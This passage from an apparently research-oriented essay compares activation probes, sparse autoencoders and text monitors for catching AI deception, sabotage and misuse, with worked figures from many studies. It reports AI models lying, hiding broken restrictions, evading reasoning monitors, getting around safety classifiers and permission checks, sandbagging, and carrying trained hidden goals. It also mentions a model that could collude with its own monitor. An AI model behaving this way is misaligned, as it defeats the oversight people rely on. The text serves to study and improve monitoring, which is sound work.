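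Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows the problem in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model earns a reward for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could learn either. With rivals they are always opposite, which gives

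AUROC for the rewarded answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with these rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit with rivals, meaning it almost always ranked the two values in the wrong order. A probe trained on the true bit with both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the model had not erased or hidden the truth. This second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so its score doesn't show how to find the truth without such labels.

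A probe's performance can depend on small details of its training data. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen different instructions to deceive rivals and trained a probe on the model's answers to allies under one of them. Under a second instruction, this probe had an AUROC of 0.986 on answers to rivals, while a new probe trained on answers to allies under that second instruction had an AUROC of 0.080. Both probes were perfect on answers to allies, so a developer who could check only those answers would have no reason to prefer the first probe.

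Results from earlier layers are more hopeful. In the models where the final-layer probe tracked the wrong thing, Jayabahu found that probes trained only on allies tracked the true bit perfectly at earlier layers. Mallen and colleagues also got their best results from fairly early layers in the quirky-model experiments. However, the prompt in Jayabahu's game contains the secret bit, so an early layer may just hold a copy of it. The result may not carry over to a case like judging a turbine blade, whose condition the model cannot copy from its prompt.

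Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own. A direct experiment could use a power-plant simulator, which would give the experimenters the truth even where careful reviewers are wrong:

1. A model writes command sequences for the simulated plant and has an incentive to cause hidden damage in some of them, but no instruction to do so.
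2. Reviewers see the commands and the instrument readings, take as long as they like, and decide whether each sequence caused damage.
3. The experimenters train a probe only on cases where the reviewers were right, and fix its layer and threshold.
4. They then test it on cases where the simulator shows that the reviewers were wrong.

| Damage in the simulator | Reviewers' verdict | Use | Probe for damage | Probe for the verdict |
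|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Damage | Training | High score | High score |
| No | Safe | Training | Low score | Low score |
| Yes | Safe | Test | High score | Low score |
| No | Damage | Test | Low score | High score |

On the two test rows, a probe that tracks damage would have an AUROC for damage close to 1, and one that tracks the verdict would have an AUROC close to 0. A probe that had learned only the look of the examples should score about 0.5 if the experimenters matched the command sequences for length, format and vocabulary. They would also need to train a new probe on the simulator's own labels. If that probe did no better than a classifier given only the commands, the model probably did not represent the damage, and the experiment would not show whether the first probe had learned damage or the verdict.

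Existing experiments cover parts of this design, and their results conflict. Among probes trained on the quirky models' honest answers, the best recovered most of the truth when the models were not honest. On the measurement tampering stories, probes trained on the trusted set ranked fakes above real successes. Neither experiment included examples that a person had inspected carefully and judged wrongly.

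The hardest part may be finding a suitable model. In a version of Jayabahu's game where the model had to work out the secret bit itself, none of the models tested deceived rivals reliably. A more capable model might, but the experimenters would then have to keep it from learning which sequences they use as tests. Even a clear success would apply first to simulated plants and to reviewers whose mistakes a simulator can expose.

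## How probes compare with monitors that read the text

When people can recognise a failure, developers can also give the transcript to a language model and ask whether anything went wrong. This kind of text monitor reads inputs or outputs but not activations. It costs far more to run than a probe, so a probe can be worth having even if it is less accurate. It is harder to establish whether a probe also catches failures that an equally capable reader would miss. The largest comparisons provide little evidence on this because they test monitors on users' requests rather than the model's behaviour.

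### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with text monitors on conversations they call high-stakes. They use the term for the user's situation, such as a patient's need for medical advice, so a conversation can be high-stakes even if the model behaves perfectly. Their stakes labels were positively correlated with deception by Llama-3.3-70B on some datasets and uncorrelated on others. Where the model had to tell an auditor about a possible rule violation, deception was less common when the stakes were higher. A probe for stakes therefore cannot replace a probe for misconduct.

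GPT-4o wrote the training data in pairs. For one pair, it invented a coastal town where a chemical plant illegally dumps waste and a school where students are losing interest in a composting project, then wrote an anxious question a user might ask in each situation. The roughly 8,000 examples vary in language, length, tone and style. A classifier using only word counts correctly classified 88.9% of the training data, and the researchers removed the examples that were easiest to classify from telltale words.

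The researchers tested the probes on six other collections, which included medical reports, social media posts and records of models using tools. GPT-4o labelled these too. When the researchers labelled 20 examples from each collection themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78%. The labels are fairly consistent, but the probes may have learned GPT-4o's own idea of high stakes. The researchers also discarded every conversation that GPT-4o found ambiguous, which makes the test easier than real traffic.

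The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on the six collections, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic test data. It beat all the text monitors with about 1 billion parameters and did about as well as those with 8 to 12 billion. But the probe reads the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, so the fairest comparison is with the same model prompted to judge the text. The paper gives that monitor an AUROC of 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both higher than the probe's. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the probe scored 0.887 and the prompted model either 0.877 or 0.916, so it is unclear which was better.

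Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the test setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune the text monitors on the same examples, so the comparison does not show that probes benefit more from the examples than text monitors would.

The researchers also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand. The probe gave a false alarm on a prompt about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and the alarm disappeared when they removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" and jokes sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes conversations. Text monitors may make similar mistakes, but the researchers examined these errors only in the probe.

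The argument for the probe is that it needs far less computation than a text monitor. By the researchers' count, the attention probe adds 16,384 arithmetic operations per token. A text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion per token, about a million times as many, and one with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion, or 8.5 million times as many.

### Misuse and very long prompts

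Anthropic has used separate language models to screen prompts for dangerous requests. Screening prompts sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In their 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for cheaper ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They compared probes on a large Claude model with text classifiers built from smaller Claude models, and trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts.

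A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest text classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the large model. A better probe scored every token, kept a running average in which each new score counted for half, and took the highest value the average reached. If all the other tokens score 0, a single token scoring 0.9 raises the average to 0.45, while five such tokens in a row raise it to 0.87. This probe was more accurate than a text classifier that used 2% as much compute as the large model, but less accurate than one that used 9%.

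Like Roger's comparison with BERT, this one compares a probe with text monitors much weaker than the model whose activations it reads. When Cunningham and colleagues retrained the whole large model as a text classifier, it did better than any of the probes. Retraining only its last layer worked almost as well.

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Prompts to Gemini can be as long as a million tokens, which makes it much harder to combine the token scores. If 100 harmful tokens in a 900,000-token prompt each score +6 and all the others score −2, the mean is −1.999. An attention probe that gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one raises the combined score only to −1.98, because the harmful tokens together still get just 0.2% of the total weight.

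Taking the maximum token score finds the harmful passage, but false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores as high as a harmful one, a harmless 1,000-token prompt raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time.

The researchers' MultiMax probe computes

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it. Each vector vₕ can look for a different sign of an attack, and the probe adds up the highest value that each one finds anywhere in the prompt. Another design, the rolling attention probe, computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. One odd token therefore has less influence than it would on a plain maximum. The table compares these designs on long prompts.

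| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

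In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed most of the attacks, yet they describe its problem there as too many false alarms. The percentages imply that the test contained only about 231 long attacks, of which Flash missed 14 and the rolling attention probe missed 7.

Training on long prompts also solved the attention probe's problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. A better design can therefore replace long training examples, but it did not remove the need for varied data. In conversations that started innocently and became malicious over several turns, the rolling attention probe missed 26% of the attacks, and Flash missed 14%. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind. More of them might have helped, but the paper reports no separate test of this.

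Kramár and colleagues compare the monitors overall using a weighted error rate in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. Flash scored 2.04%, the rolling attention probe 2.64% and Flash Lite, a smaller Gemini model, 3.71%. The uncertainty in these scores is large. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash.

The probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks, but Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with only 7% for the probe. Flash was better at following a conversation as it turned malicious, so a system that uses both could do better than either one alone.

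### A cheap filter before an expensive reader

In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks everything and forwards some cases to an expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its cost as

total cost = c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap monitor, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of harmless prompts that the cheap monitor forwards. Harmful prompts are rare enough to leave out.

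Suppose the expensive monitor is as large as the model that answers the user, so c₂ is 100% of that model's cost. The table uses the costs that Cunningham and colleagues assume for the cheap monitor. Their figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative because the true ones are confidential.

| Cheap monitor | Its own cost | Total if it forwards 5% | Total if it forwards 1% | Share it can forward on a budget of 5% |
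|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running-average probe | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Small text classifier | 2% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 9.25% | 5.25% | 0.75% |
| Medium text classifier | 9% | 14% | 10% | None |

When compute is limited, the more of it the first monitor uses, the less text the second, more compute-intensive monitor can read. In the experiments, the probe was the best first stage when total compute had to stay below 5%. Both the probe and the retrained layer cut compute to less than a tenth with little loss of accuracy.

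In this design, the text monitor cannot catch harmful prompts that the probe misses. If the probe forwards 90% of harmful prompts and the text monitor catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 81%. Even so, some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the probe cleared harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged. They did not test whether the cascades keep this advantage when attackers target the probe.

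Kramár and colleagues used a probe to flag the highest-scoring prompts directly and sent only the uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in some places and 3% in another, and 3% fits the reported cost better.

McKenzie and colleagues forwarded the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a text monitor, then averaged the two monitors' scores. Forwarding 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor worked as well as using that monitor on everything. Adding a text monitor usually helped even when it was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. However, no combination of probe and text monitor beat the best performance of the prompted 70-billion-parameter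 model. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell where the probe was least certain. In real traffic, nearly all conversations are harmless, so the median would fall among ordinary harmless ones. The researchers do not recommend this rule for deployment.

Cascades save money, but a developer who wants to prevent even one catastrophic action may prefer to run both monitors on every action and hold any action that either one flags. In the example above, this costs 0.1% more than running the text monitor alone. If each monitor misses 20% of failures and their misses are independent, only 4% of failures get past both. If they miss the same failures, 20% still get through, and the probe only adds false alarms.

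### What activations could reveal beyond the text

A model's activations depend entirely on its weights and the text it has processed. When a user asks for help with a cyberattack, the evidence of bad intent is in the prompt, and a capable text monitor can find it. A text monitor that is another copy of the same model computes similar activations and can then reason about them for as long as the developer will pay. It isn't surprising that such monitors matched or beat the probes on misuse.

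Whether the model itself is misbehaving, by contrast, may depend on something in the weights that never appears in the transcript. Suppose a coding agent leaves a security hole. A text monitor can find the hole, but the same code could be a mistake or sabotage. The agent's activations may differ between the two cases, whereas a copy of the agent used as a monitor might, as Roger warned, give a deceptive report.

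Hollinsworth and colleagues' study of sabotage by agents supports this argument, since their best probes outperformed the text monitors. But those probes were also trained on a large set of lies, so their advantage may not come only from access to activations. In Raghav's experiment on leaked secrets, a classifier that only counted words performed almost as well as the probe.

The post *Rogue AI Agents* describes work on sandbagging by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which deception probes trained off-policy did well while a prompted text monitor got worse as the tasks became harder. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes got worse too.

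### Monitors on the laboratories' own models

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) gives the clearest published case of activations providing information that the text did not. Early versions of this model sometimes broke restrictions and tried to hide it. Anthropic examined the activations from these episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Features that the researchers associate with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, even where the model's written reasoning and output left its intentions ambiguous.

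This is evidence that activations can help investigators interpret an episode, but Anthropic already knew which episodes to examine. It does not show how many cover-ups a monitor would catch, or how often the same features are active in harmless work. A feature for concealment might also be active when concealment is only the topic, for example when a model writes code to hide a password from view.

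Anthropic also monitored activations on a large scale during the model's reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b* of an independent online summary, an automated system sampled training transcripts, flagged those in which features for deception, reward hacking or similar concepts reached the 99th percentile, then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. This resembles a cascade, because the threshold flags many ordinary transcripts by design and a later step filters them. With 50 independent features and a 1% threshold for each, about 39% of transcripts would trigger at least one flag.

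The system found cases of strategic manipulation, security bypasses and rule-breaking during training. In one example on the same summary's *White-Box Interpretability* page, a feature for guilt and shame was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. But the feature responded to terms like "dishonest" in the model's own text, which a text monitor could also have read. The model's awareness of being tested is a better example of something the text may leave out. In about 29% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested (summary, *Overview*).

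Later reports give rates of misconduct but do not show how much monitoring activations helped to detect it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) says that monitoring of internal use caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. In September 2026, Anthropic reported rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic attributes both sets of findings to "internal deployment monitoring", which could include text monitors.

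OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor the coding agents that its own staff use. The monitor reads the agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that it reviews tens of millions of interactions. Blockchain News reports that it caught every interaction that employees had independently reported. Employees can report only what they notice, so this result does not measure how often the monitor misses failures that people would overlook.

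OpenAI has since found that, under adversarial conditions, models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly when researchers instructed them to. This strengthens the case for a monitor that does not depend on what the model writes, but it does not show that a probe would have caught those attempts.

Real misconduct may also be so rare that no single monitor is enough. Anthropic's offline monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. At a rate of one in a million, a probe that flags 1% of harmless transcripts would send about 10,000 of every million to a text monitor. If the text monitor wrongly flagged 1% of those, people would have to read about 100 transcripts to find at most one cover-up, which is manageable if they can recognise it.

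### Misuse detection has labels

The success of misuse probes is weak evidence that probes will work in cases people cannot judge. Cybersecurity experts can tell whether a prompt asks for help with an attack, so a misuse probe works even if it has only learned to predict what they would say. In the power plant, a probe that had only learned to predict an engineer's answer would fail, because the engineer cannot judge the case.

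Misuse researchers also use labels to build the monitor. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, then used labelled validation data to choose among the resulting probes and set the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used. For cases people cannot judge, developers would have to make these choices using easier examples and hope the choices would also work on the harder ones.

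Cascades are a particular problem when people cannot judge the case. Suppose a probe correctly detects that a command sequence will crack a turbine blade, and forwards the sequence to a text monitor that can judge turbine commands no better than the power plant's engineers can. The text monitor finds nothing wrong and clears the sequence, which discards the only correct warning. Developers would have had good reason to let the text monitor overrule the probe, because they would have seen it correct many of the probe's mistakes on recognisable failures.

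## Do elaborate interpretability and validation improve on a simple probe?

A text monitor that shares people's blind spots cannot confirm a probe's warning, so developers may want to study the model's internals more closely. Interpretability research offers many ways to do this, but most take far more work than training a linear classifier. Buck Shlegeris uses the coup probe as a baseline for such methods, for example when developers want to argue from a model's internal mechanisms that it is safe to deploy. If a probe trained on a few dozen written examples of catastrophes catches just as much, the elaborate method adds work without improving detection. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 discussion among safety researchers, one participant similarly urges the field to do immediately useful work, partly because other people can evaluate it in simple ways.

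### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Most of the direct comparisons involve sparse autoencoders. For an activation a, a sparse autoencoder computes one number for each feature in its dictionary, then sets most of them to zero:

f = select(W·a + c)

W has one row per feature, and "select" might keep only the 64 largest numbers. A second set of weights reconstructs the activation from f, and training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible. People can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

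A probe can then read the features instead of the activation, with score = u·f + b. Without the selection step, this would be an ordinary linear probe, because

u·(W·a + c) + b = (Wᵀu)·a + (u·c + b)

Any advantage must therefore come from the selection step, from restricting the probe to a few features, or from how it combines tokens. Researchers had particular hopes for the restriction, because a plain probe has thousands of weights and can pick up many small quirks of its training examples, whereas a probe with five features can rely on only five concepts.

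Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with probes that had to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. The training data included jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals, and harmful-looking requests with a harmless purpose, such as counting the words in a dangerous question. The test on new data used different sources, jailbreaks and harmless purposes.

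The plain probe was nearly perfect even on the new data. The best single autoencoder feature did worse. Probes that used five or more features nearly matched the plain probe on data like the training data, but lost more accuracy than it did on the new data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations helped, but its probes still did worse than the plain probe. The plain probe was so close to perfect that the autoencoder could at best have tied with it, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder tasks.

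The autoencoder's features did help the researchers notice that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison, which helped the plain probe too. They think they could have found the problem without the autoencoder, given more time. After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, though it still recommends them for exploring unexplained behaviour.

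Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on more than 100 datasets. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports that this comparison showed little or no benefit from autoencoders in a variety of settings, unless the probe used each feature's maximum over all the tokens.

Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, got better results for autoencoders. They used activations from a version of GPT-4o and an autoencoder with about half a million features, trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. They tested four methods on harassment, violence, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews. One, a "prompted probe", adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and reads the activation at the end of the prompt.

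| Method | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a yes or no | When labels were scarce | Factual errors, where every kind of probe did much better |
| Plain probe on the last token | Sentiment, and other tasks with many labels | Most tasks with few labels |
| Prompted probe | Tasks with few labels, and new languages and formats | It needs extra computation for every text |
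| Autoencoder features, maximum over tokens | Harassment, violence and factual errors, with many labels | Sentiment with few labels, and two of four tests on new kinds of data |

The autoencoder did better than a plain probe when labels were plentiful and the evidence was spread over the text. The selection step contributed little, because the probe did equally well when Tillman and Mossing took the maximum of each feature before setting any to zero. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens helped, but taking the maximum of raw activations did not. Suppose a feature for threats has a value of 5 on one token of a 300-token passage and 0 elsewhere. Its maximum is 5, however long the passage is. A coordinate of the raw activation mixes many features, so its maximum may come from a token that has nothing to do with threats.

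The result on factual errors calls for some caution. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising which questions the model finds hard, without evaluating the answer.

Suppose a developer monitors a 2,000-token conversation for 20 kinds of content, with a 50-token question for each. If the questions come first, the model has to process the conversation again for each one, for a total of 20 × 2,050 = 41,000 tokens. If they come last, the model processes the conversation only once, for a total of 2,000 + 20 × 50 = 3,000 tokens. Putting the questions last worked almost as well. But Tillman and Mossing warn that the question could act as a signal to a model that colludes with its own monitor. A plain probe gives no such signal, because it uses activations the model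 has already computed.

They did not compare any of these methods with a fine-tuned text monitor under controlled conditions, but they mention that a much smaller fine-tuned model, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), features from an autoencoder on Gemma 2 27B did not clearly improve on plain activations at detecting lies, and their average scores were mostly equal or slightly lower. The comparison used a single layer, and a concept spread over many features there might need only a few at another layer. The main exception was "harm pressure", where the features improved some probes. In these tests, a user says a correct answer will help them do harm, and researchers count a wrong answer as a lie. When Smith and colleagues tried a prompt of this kind, from an earlier version of the dataset, on Gemma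 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. It is doubtful that a deception detector should flag such an answer.

### Larger probes and descriptions in words

A probe can also be made more elaborate by having it read more activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four probe designs on their collection of lies. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers, and the most complex is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. On most of the larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of one another at detecting sabotage. But on Kimi K3, the transformer and a design that uses how activations vary together across tokens reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the linear probes. Developers can find such differences by testing on recognisable sabotage, so they don't need to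 decide in advance whether simple probes are enough.

Other tools describe activations in words. LatentQA trains a second model on activations paired with questions and answers about them, for example about the first model's goals or persona (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). It is uncertain how well the second model handles activations unlike those in its training data, so newer tools use more varied data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training such a model on questions about a system prompt, on seven classification tasks turned into yes-or-no questions, and on predicting the text before or after the tokens whose activations it receives.

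Such an oracle can answer questions for which nobody has built a probe, so it is useful for generating hypotheses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines a weakness of oracles as detectors. The activations can contain a concept that the oracle cannot express, so developers cannot treat a "no" as evidence that nothing is wrong. The training questions include "Is this statement true?", so the oracle too could learn to answer with either the truth or human opinion, and it is large enough to simulate a person's reasoning.

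### The cost of validation

A plain probe is therefore hard to beat on tasks where researchers have labels. Pragmatic interpretability judges a tool by whether it performs a measurable task, even if nobody understands in detail how the model works. The online essay *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that comparing methods this way leaves out some of the work, because developers who skip that understanding when they build a probe need it later to find out whether the probe works.

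The essay's argument is about deception that the text does not reveal. It does not object to probes for jailbreaks, since people can label those from the text. To label an example as deceptive, researchers may need to know what the model was thinking, which is what they wanted to learn from the probe. If they instruct the model to deceive, the probe may detect the instruction instead of the deception. The essay allows that extensive tests of behaviour may be good enough.

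*Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability, supports the change but warns that the more researchers optimise a substitute task, the further it may drift from the real goal. For cases people cannot judge, researchers have to use a substitute that people can judge, so it differs from the goal in the respect that matters.

Smith and colleagues explain in more detail why labels for deception are uncertain. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model acts in order to influence someone's beliefs. They discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have picked up the habit without any plan. The same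 doubt applies to the sleeper agents on which Anthropic tested its defection probes, since the trigger may only set off a trained response.

Role-play is another source of doubt. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When asked who would most likely write such prompts, the model often guessed an AI safety researcher.

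Other prompts may change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, although it almost always dropped its role in the MASK scenarios when told that it could stop. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore be sincere. Researchers who assume that a model's beliefs stay the same across prompts could mislabel such a claim as a lie.

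Uncertain labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's deceptive examples are role-play and 20% are strategic deception, while its honest examples contain neither. A detector that responds only to strategic deception, and detects it perfectly, does no better than chance at separating role-play from honest examples, so its AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A detector that responds only to role-play, and detects it perfectly, scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A developer who chose by AUROC would pick the second detector, which misses all the strategic deception.

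Labelling transcripts by the model's written reasoning makes some deceptive ones easier to identify, but Smith and colleagues point out that it counts deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. A benchmark labelled this way cannot show whether a detector works when the model keeps its plan out of its reasoning. They also consider labelling only known falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. This avoids questions about intent, but researchers still need to establish what the model believes.

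### What each test can establish

The most direct test is to train a probe on some kinds of failure and apply it to others. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the number of kinds tested, since a thousand examples of one kind may share the same giveaway. If a probe passes on all of n kinds drawn at random, the 95% upper limit on the share of new kinds it would miss is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 26% for ten kinds and 10% for 28. The limit applies only to new kinds from the same pool, which can include only failures that researchers can recognise. Natarajan and colleagues recommend separate probes for separate threats, which would mean repeating the test for each probe.

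#### Model organisms

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a particular flaw, so they know the flaw is there even if nobody could find it from the outside. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. They asked each one about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have, so its denials were lies in the first case and honest in the second. On five of the eight, probing separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. A 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues, who created seven of the eight models, had found probes ineffective.

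In this test, the elaborate transformer probe did no better than asking the model whether it had lied and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and to denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for this simple measure.

In the strictest version, two models denied having a particular goal, but only one of them had it. The transcripts had the same structure, and the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A probe that only detected which model was speaking could pass this test, but not the previous one, where a single model gave both kinds of denial. A probe that only detected whether a topic had appeared in the model's fine-tuning data could pass both.

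Another of the eight models provides some evidence against this last explanation. It recommended a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, only to users with an enterprise account. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise users at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users, although the model's weights and the topic of the question were the same. An audit through a free account would therefore have found almost nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal.

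The probe did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at maths. The researchers concluded, partly from using activation oracles, that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal. If researchers could always blame the model organism when a probe failed, the test would mean little. But here they could check the explanation by putting an example of the underperformance in the prompt, which raised the AUROC to 0.93.

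Like Anthropic's sleeper agents, other model organisms may be too easy to probe. Narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces of its goal in a model's activations, though mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of them.

To use a probe on a suspect model, developers also need to know how harmless models score. If the suspect is harmless and its average score comes from the same distribution as those of n other harmless models, it will still have the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1). That is 12.5% with seven other harmless models, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* adds that differences in training method, writing style or answer length may make the models hard to compare. Validating a probe could therefore require dozens of specially trained models, even though the probe itself takes very little compute to run.

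#### Causal interventions

Changing the activations along a probe's direction, as in the reward-hacking experiments, can show that the direction influences behaviour. This test needs no labels for the cases people cannot judge, but it does not show what the direction represents. Suppose an AI chooses power-plant commands that engineers will approve. Deleting its representation of "the engineers will approve" would change its choices, but deleting "the turbine is undamaged" might change them too, since the model could use both. A change in its choices therefore would not show which of the two the probe had found.

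A simpler control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Probes and sparse autoencoders can both give plausible results on such a network, so if the probe scores well there, the result does not depend on anything the model has learned.

#### Tests of what the model knows

To establish that a model knows the answer, Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

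- The conversation contains clear evidence, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
- The model gives the answer reliably once the researchers remove whatever gave it a reason to say something else.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

For the second kind, they selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten tries. They added a hint pointing to another answer and counted the response as deceptive if the model switched. For Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, both the transformer probe and the model's own probabilities detected these switches almost perfectly.

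They also used 90 political questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. A judge from a developer in another country supplied the labels. All four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Researchers had not planted these falsehoods, so the result avoids the main weakness of model organisms. However, people with access to independent sources can still recognise the falsehoods.

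Developers could use the same approach on a command sequence for a power plant by repeatedly asking the model, in a neutral setting, whether the commands will damage the turbine. Consistent answers would suggest that the model has a stable view, but would not show that the view is correct or that the model has stopped hiding it. Smith and colleagues note that questioning is least reliable when developers most need the answer, which is when a model is keeping up a lie.

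These tests can rule out many bad probes, but they cannot rule out a human simulator unless they include cases that people would get wrong. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* claims that even many more interpretability results would not be enough to build a reliable detector. A reader who liked much of its reasoning called this claim poorly calibrated.

### Classifiers that behave identically

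The strongest case for elaborate methods comes from Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher. He considers two classifiers that give the same answer on every input available for testing, though only one does what its developers intended. Because testing cannot distinguish them, the developers have to compare how the classifiers reach their answers.

His worked example uses short biographies of professors and nurses. The classifier should identify the profession, but in the training data every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman.

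| | Professor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Man | In the training data | Only in the final test |
| Woman | Only in the final test | In the training data |

Marks and his collaborators trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It was in effect a plain probe. On a balanced test set its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the profession only 62% of the time. To repair it without using the balanced data, they took the following steps:

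1. They trained sparse autoencoders on several parts of the model.
2. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers. If a feature has the value fᵢ, the effect of switching it off is roughly fᵢ times the rate at which the score changes with fᵢ. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
3. They looked at the texts that activated each of these features, and judged that 55 of them had to do with gender.
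4. They switched those 55 off.

The classifier's accuracy on professions rose to 89%. After retraining on the original biased data with the gender features still off, it reached 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. The labels did not separate gender from profession, so that distinction had to come from people who understood what the features meant.

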